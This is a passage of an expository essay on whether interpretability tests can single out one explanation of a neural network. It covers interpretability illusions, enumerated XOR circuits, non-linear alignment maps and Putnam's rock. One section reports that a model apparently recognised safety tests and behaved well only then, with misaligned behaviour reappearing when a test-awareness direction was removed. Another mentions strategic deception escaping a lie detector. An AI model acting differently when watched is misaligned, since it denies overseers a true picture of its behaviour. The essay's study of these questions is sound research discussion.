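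Researchers often use far fewer. He and colleagues simulated the common practice of scoring many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and reporting whether any clears the threshold. The best of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck, so when the claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

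More prompts of the same kind would fix that error, but they won't help if all the prompts share a relevant feature. Imagine a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1. A middle unit copies the first input, the output copies the middle unit, and nothing uses the second input. Suppose the two inputs are equal in all the available data, so researchers only ever test (0, 0) and (1, 1). Someone proposes that the network copies its second input to the output through the middle unit.

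This explanation passes every test. In each one, the output equals the second input. If an experimenter sets the middle unit to 1 when the inputs are (0, 0), the output becomes 1, as the explanation predicts. The explanation fails only on the untested input (1, 0), where it predicts 0 but the network outputs 1.

Adding the condition "when both inputs are equal" would make the predictions correct, but the explanation would still be wrong about which input affects the output, even when the inputs are equal. In a network this small, anyone who looks at the weights will notice the mistake. In a large network, full access lets researchers run any prompt they like, but they would first have to suspect that two features of their prompts always occur together, and then write prompts that separate them.

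### Swaps that open an unused path

An intervention can also produce the predicted output without showing how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that takes one number, $x$, and returns it unchanged:

$$(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x),\qquad \text{output}=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3$$

It seems obvious that $h_3$ carries the number. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero. Now suppose someone claims instead that the sum $h_1+h_2$ carries it. To test this with a base of 1 and a source of 5, the experimenter gives $h_1+h_2$ the value it has in the source run and leaves $h_1-h_2$ and $h_3$ as they were in the base run:

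| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, $x=1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, $x=5$ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with $h_3$ from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with $h_1+h_2$ from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both claims pass for every pair of inputs. In the last row, the swap sets $h_2$ to 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the swap works through a dormant pathway, which could affect the output but ordinarily doesn't.

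Makelov and colleagues report the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must supply the right name. An earlier analysis had found that one block of neurons in the middle of the network contributed very little, and swapping the whole block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. Yet swapping only a single direction in the block, found by distributed alignment search, weakened this preference by 46.7% on average. The block's output weights map at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions to zero. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that those weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. If the direction had carried the information in ordinary runs, removing a part that can't affect the output should have made little difference.

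They don't conclude that such swaps are useless. Swapping along a direction elsewhere in the model, at a point where the earlier layers' outputs have been added together, weakened the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. After the same removal, the swap still weakened it by 127.5%. They also had other evidence for that location, because people had already worked out much of the circuit by hand.

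Several developers of distributed alignment search object to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) apply the same removal test to $h_3$ in the small network. They calculate that swapping along what remains of that direction changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas the full swap changes it to 5. The test would therefore reject the direction that everyone regards as genuine.

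Wu and colleagues get 1.8 because they leave the remaining piece at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as a swap along a direction normally requires, gives an output of 5. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the disputed direction, and without rescaling that direction gets 2.6, which is better than $h_3$'s 1.8. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test doesn't identify the illusion in this network, although their arithmetic understates how well $h_3$ can do.

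There is a deeper reason for this, which a little algebra makes visible. The output can also be written as

$$2h_2+h_3=(h_1+h_2)+(h_2+h_3-h_1)$$

In ordinary runs the second bracket is always zero, so in this form $h_1+h_2$ carries the number and the rest is dormant. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because rotating the coordinates gives the disputed direction the role of $h_3$. They think GPT-2 is different because a similar rotation there would have to mix activations from separate components of the model.

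Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The disputed direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of trials, while they have seen success rates of around 85% in other work. Makelov and colleagues give a reason not to rely on the 4.2% figure. Several components together determine which name the model picks, so one that moves the preference halfway is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

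The drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is hard to dismiss, and it makes the direction in GPT-2 a poor guide to what the block ordinarily does. Wu and colleagues would still count a substantiated effect of this kind as a real fact about the network's causal structure. In the small network, the two groups agree on every weight and activation but disagree about which descriptions of those numbers are good explanations. A more complete recording wouldn't help resolve that disagreement.

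### Finding the right tool

Every result so far depends on which tests someone thought of running. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a general account of this in *Position*. They call a set of hypotheses an equivalence class if the available interactions with a model can't distinguish between them. Evidence can at best show which class contains the true hypothesis. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value for every hypothesis in a class and different values for different classes.

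They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up will not reveal the difference, however carefully someone does it, but bringing a magnet close to them will.

The both-equalities algorithm looked like the wrong account of the network trained on the equality task until the experimenters swapped values in rotated coordinates.

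The same limit applies to the data. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in a collection of texts, a method that learns from those changes can't separate the two. The method may find something in the network that varies with both, and a researcher thinking only about sentiment will probably call it sentiment.

A successful swap also doesn't rule out other mechanisms. It shows that swapping those components is enough to change the output under the conditions tested. Swapping other components might change it too, and the network might have produced the same output without the ones that were swapped. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, for instance because they called a circuit "the" circuit for a behaviour. They attribute this to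 unsettled terminology and don't infer that the findings are unreliable.

White-box access gives interpretability researchers an advantage here. A physicist without a magnet has to get one, and for some questions in physics nobody can build the necessary instrument. With a neural network, researchers can make any intervention as soon as someone describes it. They can therefore test any precise claim, but what they know at a given time depends on the tests they have run. Equivalence classes shrink when someone thinks of a new test, which is the kind of idea that Stanford thinks scientists often fail to have.

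### A fully recorded microprocessor

Many people in neuroscience have hoped that large, detailed recordings would lead to understanding on their own. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on a classical computer chip. Engineers understand the chip at every level, from its overall logic down to single transistors, and Jonas and Kording could perform any experiment on it. They applied popular data analysis methods from neuroscience and checked whether these recovered what the engineers already knew.

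The methods found plenty of structure in the data but gave no meaningful account of how the chip processes information. In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and tested whether the chip could still run each of three video games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that those transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. But they perform elementary operations, such as parts of an addition, which that game happens to need.

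The results of disabling each transistor were correct and reproducible, but the investigators lacked the idea of an adder. Anyone who had that idea could have quickly confirmed it with the same access, so the study doesn't count against the claim that full access makes testing easy. The study also used methods designed for brains. Swapping values to test a specific algorithm is a more powerful technique, but it requires an algorithm to test, and the data didn't supply one.

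Jonas and Kording could tell that the analyses had failed because the engineers' manuals already contained the right answer. Most neural networks have no such manual. Olah raises this problem in the essay that lists the advantages of access. A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear, a patch of fur, or something that often appears alongside dogs. He writes that nobody knows the range of functions a neuron is likely to perform, so researchers "can't just pin down a couple hypotheses and devise an experiment to separate them". He recommends generating images that activate the neuron strongly, partly because they may contain something nobody had thought of.

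## Many explanations of one fully known network

For a very small network, researchers can choose a simple type of explanation, have a computer list every explanation of that type, and test them all. Méloux and colleagues did this to find out whether the usual interpretability tests leave only one explanation for a given behaviour.

The main example is a network that computes XOR, short for "exclusive or". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and a single output, which makes 18 connections. There are at most 262,144 ways to keep some connections and delete the others, and a computer can go through them one by one.

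### Two ways to search

Some interpretability researchers find a circuit and then work out what it computes, while others propose an algorithm and then look for where it runs in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches.

For the circuit-first search, they took each possible circuit, deleted everything outside it, and ran what remained as its own network. They called a circuit perfect if it made no mistakes. They then interpreted the perfect circuits one unit at a time. An interpretation gives each unit a threshold and a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the unit's activation is above the threshold exactly when the gate outputs 1.

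For the algorithm-first search, they started with a formula for XOR, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both are", which has two intermediate steps, "at least one" and "not both". They looked for units that could hold each step and tested these mappings from steps to units with interchange interventions. They called a mapping perfect if the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for every variable, and left out mappings that another perfect one already covered.

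The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, which makes about 45,500 explanations of one network. This is an undercount, because the search left out gates spread over several units. In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas by hand. Both passed, with 159 perfect mappings in total. So the tests didn't determine which algorithm the network runs, or where in the network it runs.

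### One circuit with 24 interpretations

It is hard to know what to make of these totals without seeing what the explanations disagree about. For another XOR network of the same shape, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a single circuit. The circuit has two units in each hidden layer. Call them P and Q in the first layer and R and S in the second. The thresholds in the list imply the following ranges for their activations:

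| Inputs that are 1 | P | Q | R | S | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | above 0.321 | above 0.693 | 0.151 to 0.397 | 0.777 to 0.987 | 0 |
| Exactly one | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | below 0.151 | above 0.987 | 1 |
| Both | below −0.003 | below 0.230 | above 0.397 | below 0.777 | 0 |

Every unit has three levels of activation, but an interpretation allows only two values, so each threshold can go in two places. If the threshold for R is 0.151, R is "on" when the two inputs are equal. If it is 0.397, R is "on" only when both inputs are 1.

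In one of the 24 interpretations, R represents whether the inputs are equal, and the network outputs the opposite of R without using S. In another, S represents whether exactly one input is 1, and the network copies S to the output without using R. Both interpretations fit the activations for every input.

These two interpretations conflict, and swapping one activation would count against at least one of them. The test is to run the network on (1, 0) with R's activation replaced by its value from a run on (0, 0). The output should change to 0 if it is the opposite of R, and stay at 1 if it copies S.

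The circuit-first search compared gates only with activations from ordinary runs, without this swap, so its total of about 45,500 overstates how much full access leaves undecided. The 159 mappings are better evidence because they had passed every single-variable swap.

Each perfect circuit can compute XOR on its own, but in the complete network several of them may contribute to the same output. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require a causal reason for leaving a component out of an explanation. They don't think a preference for simplicity would be enough. It would be odd to dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more unit, and in their experiments, preferring simpler explanations still left more than one.

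### Listed rivals and unlisted ones

None of these explanations was unconceived. Méloux and colleagues decided that an explanation would consist of gates with two values, and that rule generated all the candidates, so nobody had to think of each one separately. The experiment demonstrates underdetermination among known rivals, since many of them passed the standard tests even with every weight and activation available.

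A researcher who had thought of only one formula for the XOR network, and found only one perfect mapping for it, would see every swap have the predicted effect. Nothing in the results would lead them to suspect that the other 158 mappings or the second formula existed. A perfect score is therefore poor evidence that the researcher has considered every candidate explanation. Even with full access to the network, some wrong explanations may never fail a standard test, and so may never prompt a search for better ones.

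The table above suggests an explanation that was not on the list. P and Q both become less active as the number of 1s in the input rises from zero to one to two. Perhaps the first layer counts the 1s, and the second layer responds to whether the count is one. A count from zero to two has three values, so it can't be a single variable in an explanation built from two-valued gates. Counting would also explain why so many two-valued interpretations fit, because each divides the same count at a different point.

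The activations alone don't establish that the network counts, and neither would swapping P and Q together. The swap test passes automatically because those two units carry everything the rest of the circuit receives. But the example shows how a complete search through one kind of explanation can miss a natural explanation of another kind. Méloux and colleagues didn't need a complete list for their conclusion, because once two incompatible explanations have passed, adding more candidates can't make either unique.

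The experiment gives reason to expect that if researchers do overlook an explanation, a perfect score on these tests won't reveal it. It doesn't show that researchers tend to overlook good explanations. Stanford needed the history of science for that part of his argument, and the XOR network has no such history. Most people would think of the counting explanation within a few minutes. The experiment also doesn't show how many unlisted explanations there are, or that an unlisted one is usually better than the listed ones.

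### Rivals or redescriptions

The many explanations may all be different descriptions of one mechanism, and some of them clearly are. For the network in the table, the algorithm-first search accepted both "at least one input is 1, and not both are" and "it is not the case that both inputs are 1 or neither is". The two formulas can be mapped to the same two units in the first layer. A unit that holds "not both" in the first formula holds "both" in the second, with on and off reversed. No input or swap could distinguish the two, so they describe the same mechanism.

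Other explanations differ in what they cover. Philosophers who defend explanatory pluralism argue that the world is too complex for a single comprehensive explanation, and that several can coexist because they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. The both-equalities and left-only algorithms coexist in this way as descriptions of the handwritten equality network.

Méloux and colleagues reply that they ruled out this kind of harmless variety in advance. All their explanations aim to account for the same network's behaviour, and all those from the same search simplify the network in the same way. They call two such explanations incompatible if they contain different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

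This definition is too broad. It counts the two formulas with reversed labels as incompatible, and also two mappings that put "at least one" in different units of the first layer. Those mappings conflict only if each is taken to give the only location, and a network may well hold the same information twice. The two interpretations of R and S, however, make opposite predictions about a swap, so they can't be redescriptions of one mechanism. The total therefore mixes real rivals with duplicates, and Méloux and colleagues don't report how many there are of each.

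One could adopt a stricter rule and count two explanations as rivals only if they imply different results for some possible run or intervention. Researchers with full access could then decide between any two rivals, and any differences they couldn't settle would be differences in wording. This is a good answer to the worry that some questions about a network can never be settled, but it doesn't help with explanations nobody has thought of.

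### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva (2026) define sameness more exactly in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Two explanations are equivalent if they explain exactly the same networks. The two formulas with reversed labels are equivalent by this definition, because any network with units for one set of labels also has units for the other.

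Sun and Toneva use this idea to test whether two networks share an explanation without stating what that explanation is. They first make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. They measure similarity by how well weighted sums of one network's activations can reproduce the other's. If both networks work the same way, the variant should be the closer match about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer.

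To check the method, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and compare the result with the correct order, and two that look for duplicates. They then produced 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 for pairs in which one network sorts and the other looks for duplicates.

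Sun and Toneva also compared language models on the task of supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. Other researchers had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families of models use different circuits for this task. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. Two of the Pythia models were more similar to a GPT-2 model than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

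This result is useful for the problem of unconceived alternatives because the method could reveal that two networks work differently before anyone can explain either of them. If researchers had assumed one explanation covered both, a low score would be a reason to look for a second one.

However, the method can't determine which explanation of a single network is right. The interpretations of R and S concern the same circuit with the same activations, so there is no second network to compare. The method also requires a starting circuit, which determines which parts may be altered, and the main XOR network had 85 perfect circuits.

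Sun and Toneva add that their definition only works at a chosen level of detail. If only the answers matter, all correct XOR formulas are the same explanation, but if every arithmetic step matters, hardly any two networks share one. Whether two explanations are rivals therefore depends partly on how much detail the researcher wanted.

### Larger networks

Findings from networks with a handful of units may not hold for language models with billions of weights. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. Their own results give some support to each view.

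In networks trained on single logic gates, increasing the number of units per hidden layer from two to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. The circuit-first counts are again too low, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

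When Méloux and colleagues kept the width at three and trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell instead. The decrease was statistically significant up to four tasks, but further changes were not. Presumably, a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. This gives some hope that language models, which learn an enormous number of tasks, have fewer explanations, but the experiment stopped at six gates.

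Networks trained to a very low error had only slightly fewer algorithms that passed, and about as many mappings for each. Even untrained networks had several explanations when their random starting weights happened to compute a logic gate, so a perfect score doesn't show that training produced the algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a network on more realistic data, to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 784-pixel images. The network was too large to search whole, so they split it in two and searched only the second part, where three numbers pass through two layers of three units to the output. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. Each can be joined to the complete first part, so the whole classifier also has at least 3,209 circuits.

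This is weaker evidence about scale than it appears, because the searched part is about as small as the XOR network. But it shows that the problem isn't limited to inputs of two binary digits.

Language models also provide some evidence, and it too is mixed. In five models, He and colleagues found only one sufficient pair of attention heads, which shows that a location can be unique if researchers describe it coarsely enough. However, large models also have self-repair, in which other components make up for one that an experimenter has disabled. That makes it harder to tell from an intervention which parts the model normally relies on.

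Nobody can repeat the XOR count on a large model, because there are far too many circuits to list. We can still reasonably expect large models to have multiple explanations when the candidates are detailed algorithms. It is less clear what to expect when the candidates are coarse claims about which components are important.

### Explanations that predict and control

Even if several explanations of a network really are rivals, many people would see no need to choose between them as long as they all predict its outputs correctly and allow engineers to change its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic position seriously. They think it resolves the dispute between Makelov's and Wu's groups about misleading interventions, since an explanation can be useful for prediction and control whether or not it describes the network's normal mechanism.

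Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism gives the position a philosophical basis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains, van Fraassen holds that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. It doesn't require believing that the theory is right about anything unobservable. That further belief would be riskier, and van Fraassen sees no reason why someone who accepts a theory must take the extra risk.

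Van Fraassen uses "observable" to mean observable with the unaided senses, so his view doesn't transfer exactly to numbers inside a computer. But Joshi and colleagues describe a natural version of it for neural networks, in which researchers can use a feature they find in a model to predict and steer its behavior without claiming that the feature is one of the model's real concepts. On this version, it doesn't matter whether the XOR network "really" uses R or S, as long as the chosen explanation gives the right result for every input and intervention.

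The practical case comes from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

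The team's main example was Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that was linked to recognising tests. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but they got this result without first finding the one true mechanism.

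This is a strong case for partial explanations, but it also shows the limits of a purely practical standard. Google DeepMind notes that a core difficulty in such work is verifying that the new behaviour was already present and isn't a side effect of the intervention. The 8% is alarming if the model had been hiding that behaviour during tests, but much less so if subtracting the direction disturbed something else. Both explanations fit the same successful intervention, and a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know which is right.

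Rival explanations that agree on every test so far can also disagree about an input nobody has run. The network whose two inputs were equal in all the available data was a small example. Researchers who have thought of only one explanation of a language model have no particular reason to try the prompt that would refute it, so users may find that prompt first.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen made a related point about constructive empiricism. The evidence at any moment fits the claim that a theory is adequate to all observable phenomena just as well as the claim that it is adequate to those observed so far. Van Fraassen accepts that believing the first claim goes far beyond what anyone can know at the time. For a neural network, the first claim covers every prompt users will ever write. Pragmatists who want a method to keep working need something close to that claim to be true, so they have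 more at stake in the choice between rival explanations than they may think.

Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features that people can often interpret. Google DeepMind's team, which had worked on them, expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar kinds of data better than ordinary classifiers, but they generally didn't. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which didn't determine which features should carry over to new data. They argue more generally that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

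The team knows that proxies can mislead. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from the goal, and to test on different kinds of data. This advice is sensible, but it relies on someone imagining how the two could diverge.

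How much uniqueness matters depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no classifier can work with many rearrangements of the same internal information. Steering a model may require only the right group of dimensions, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the exact element that holds it. Most of the rival explanations would therefore work equally well for classification.

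One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a different objection to the new strategy, arguing that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Darwin could hardly have predicted what a theory of evolution would be good for before he had one. The team does leave room for projects that start from curiosity, but it recommends a strict time limit, ideally about two weeks, followed by a proxy task to check the result. Two weeks may be enough to notice something odd in a model, but it is a short time to come up with a new kind of explanation for it.

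## Which abstractions should count as candidates

An explanation of a network pairs an algorithm with an alignment map, so the number of candidates depends on which maps researchers allow. The two equalities in the trained network appeared only in rotated coordinates, so allowing every map might seem safest.

But just as Stanford set aside the demon who fakes all the evidence, interpretability researchers have to decide which alignment maps to take seriously. They mostly choose between three sets of maps, each of which includes the one above it:

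- **Whole units.** Each variable gets its own group of units. This fits the "privileged bases hypothesis", on which individual units are the natural places for a network to store information.
- **Linear maps.** Each variable gets its own directions or flat subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes.
- **Non-linear maps.** Any translation of a layer's activations will do if it can be reversed, even one that bends the space or cuts it into pieces.

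Geiger and colleagues' formal theory requires only that the translation be one-to-one, so it permits non-linear maps. In a 2025 paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Sutter and colleagues showed what happens if researchers use such maps.

### Every algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task:

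1. **The inputs are countable.** Someone could in principle number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with all finite strings of text.
2. **No layer loses information about the input.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. **Every answer is reachable from every layer.** For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give it.
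4. **The network is large enough.** It has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. **The network solves the task.** It gives the right answer to every input.

To see how the proof works, suppose a network for the equality task meets these conditions. Since no two inputs have the same activations, we can choose a map that turns every coordinate of a layer into a code for the whole input. If the base is (1, 1, 3, 2) and the source is (1, 2, 3, 3), every coordinate becomes 1132 for the base and 1233 for the source. We can compute any variable from this code, so the first coordinate can stand for "a equals b", for the first object, or for anything else.

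Swapping the first coordinate gives 1233, 1132 and so on, a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. The map has to translate this combination back into activations, and we can choose which ones. The combination identifies both inputs, so we can look up what the algorithm being mapped would output after the swap. We then pick activations from which the rest of the network gives the same output, which is "true" for the both-equalities algorithm and "false" for the first-object algorithm. Unused activations are always available, because uncountably many settings lead to each answer and only countably many are already in the map. The proof repeats this step through all the layers.

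Both algorithms now pass every possible swap. But the map does all the computation, and the later layers of the network only output an answer that we looked up in advance, so the perfect scores are not evidence for either algorithm.

The assumption that no layer loses information matters because a network that discards information rules out some algorithms whatever map we use. The handwritten equality network violates this assumption. The inputs (1, 1, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 3, 2) both produce 0, 0, 1, 0 in its first hidden layer. If the source's first object is 1, the first-object algorithm predicts "false" for one of these bases and "true" for the other. But the network's activations after the swap must be the same in both cases, so no map can get both right. Across all 6,561 swaps, no map could match the first-object algorithm in more than 4,536, or about 69%.

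Language models probably don't offer this protection. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct when their weights are random. This proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but earlier work suggests that trained models come close to preserving their inputs.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

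The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because it relies on perfect information about the network and the swapped activations. The proof does not imply that someone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on unseen inputs.

They therefore tried to learn such maps. For the non-linear maps, they used a reversible neural network, which can translate activations into new coordinates and back without losing information. They trained it to make swaps have the predicted effects, then tested it on swaps it had not seen in training.

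On a three-layer equality network with 16 units per layer, linear maps gave much the same pattern that Geiger and colleagues had found. The scores for "both equalities" and "left only" fell sharply in the third layer. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. Whether a researcher concluded that the variables become harder to find in later layers would therefore have depended on which type of map they used.

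Sutter and colleagues then repeated the search for both equalities on an untrained network with random weights. The most complex maps still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%.

The first-object algorithm was the exception, as its score stayed near 50% with every type of map. Follow-up experiments suggested that the hidden layers do preserve the first object, and that the map was too small to use it. If so, a larger map could raise the algorithm's score, and the low score doesn't show that even a non-linear search can rule out a bad explanation.

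For a more realistic case, the group used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was again to supply the right name at the end of a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm has one intermediate variable that records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task.

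The score was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't complete the sentences, so they fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A random network can still carry information about the names from one layer to the next, and a powerful enough map can use that information to solve the task itself. The scores were lower on the two smallest models after full training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that these models' activations bunch together late in training and make the information harder to extract.

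These results are worse for interpretability than the XOR counts. Many explanations of the XOR network passed the tests, but others still failed. If researchers allow every map, any algorithm for the task that nobody has thought of yet would do as well as the accepted one. Stanford had to argue from the historical record that such rivals exist, but here a proof shows it. Most of these rivals are no more serious than the demon, and it is hard to exclude them without also excluding the right explanation.

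### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers had a similar dispute about physical objects. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would have a mind. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers sets out Putnam's argument and replies to it.

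Putnam compares a rock, observed from 12:00 to 12:07, with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. He argues that outside radiation keeps changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. He then uses "A" for all the physical states the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for those in the other three. Under this mapping, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine would. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall was running the word processor WordStar.

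Chalmers objects that the mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. For a system to implement a machine that goes from A to B, any state of the system that corresponds to A would have to lead to one that corresponds to B, however the system got there and even if it never enters that state. In slightly different weather, the rock would have done something else. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) makes a weaker claim, that over a finite period every open system implements an automaton's trace, the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run.

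Putnam's rock is therefore a poor model for an interpretability experiment. Researchers can run a network on other inputs and swap its activations, and so test Chalmers's "if it were" claims directly. But his reply doesn't defeat Sutter and colleagues' construction, because their map gives the right result for every input and swap. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper on implementation, notes that philosophers have presumed causal and counterfactual requirements would block arguments like Putnam's. The theorem shows that such requirements can fail to block them if the mapping is unrestricted.

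Chalmers had already come close to the same result. He concedes that a system implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour if it has a memory that enters a different state for every sequence of inputs, and a dial that can be in any number of positions and stays where someone sets it. For example, a machine that always outputs zero would, with a memory and a dial, implement an automaton that checks whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, but says we seem to be "stuck with it". In the theorem, the assumption that no layer loses information plays the same role as the memory.

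Chalmers's solution was to use automata whose states have several components, and to require each component to occupy its own region of the physical system. The natural equivalent for a neural network is to give each variable its own units. That would block the trick with the coordinates, but it would also rule out the rotated coordinates that revealed the two equalities in the trained network. Chalmers suspected that his requirement might be too strong even for ordinary computers, since a machine with virtual memory stores a variable wherever there is free space.

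Requiring separate regions doesn't exclude every fake implementation either. Chalmers describes one in which each component records the entire previous state. With three components, the system triples in size at every step and is about $5\times 10^{47}$ times larger after 100 steps, which is too large to build. Sutter and colleagues also make each coordinate record everything, but they avoid this growth because a real number can have infinitely many digits. A 16-bit activation in a computer has at most 65,536 values, so Chalmers's objection applies to a literal reading of the theorem, but not to the experiments, which reached their scores on ordinary computers.

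Chalmers sees no harm in one system implementing several automata, as long as it doesn't implement all of them. Shagrir argues that even several automata can be a problem for the view that the right computation is enough for a mind, because a single system might then have different minds at once. This is less of a problem for interpretability researchers, since several good descriptions of a network can coexist, but a test that every algorithm passes can't help them separate good descriptions from bad ones.

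### Only linear maps

Most researchers already restrict themselves to linear maps. This rules out the lookup trick, because a rotation can't send each strange combination of coordinates wherever the experimenter chooses. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps scored almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained, and their scores during training roughly tracked the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour the linear representation hypothesis, though they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

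The way networks compute also gives a reason to favor linear maps. A unit first takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can pick out a variable stored along a direction in a single step. But the unit then applies a nonlinear function, and over several layers a network can use information in much more complicated forms. Sutter and colleagues see no reason to assume in advance that all information is linear. A linear map can also perform some of the computation itself, since its score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

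Recurrent networks are a clear case where the restriction excludes the right answer. These networks read a sequence one item at a time, updating a single set of activations. For *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. They first expected the networks to keep each token in its own linear subspace. Their third hypothesis was that the networks instead distinguish positions by magnitude, with the tokens stored in layers like an onion's.

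A simplified version shows why linear maps fail here. Suppose a network stores the digits 3, 7 and 2 as the single number 3.72. A later step can recover each digit, but all three lie along the same direction, so swapping the value along that direction replaces them all at once. Replacing only the 7 requires separating the digits first, and no rotation can do that.

Csordás and colleagues found only the onion solution in their smallest networks, which had 48 and 64 hidden units. A researcher who tested the correct algorithm on these networks using only linear maps could have seen it fail and concluded that the network doesn't store the tokens separately. Networks with 128 units or more did learn a separate linear subspace for each position, although their representations were also compatible with the onion mechanism. Perhaps larger networks have enough room to store variables separately, which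 would make linearity a safer assumption for language models, but an experiment on one simple task can't establish that.

Days of the week are a less damaging example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circles like these for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes three days after Saturday.

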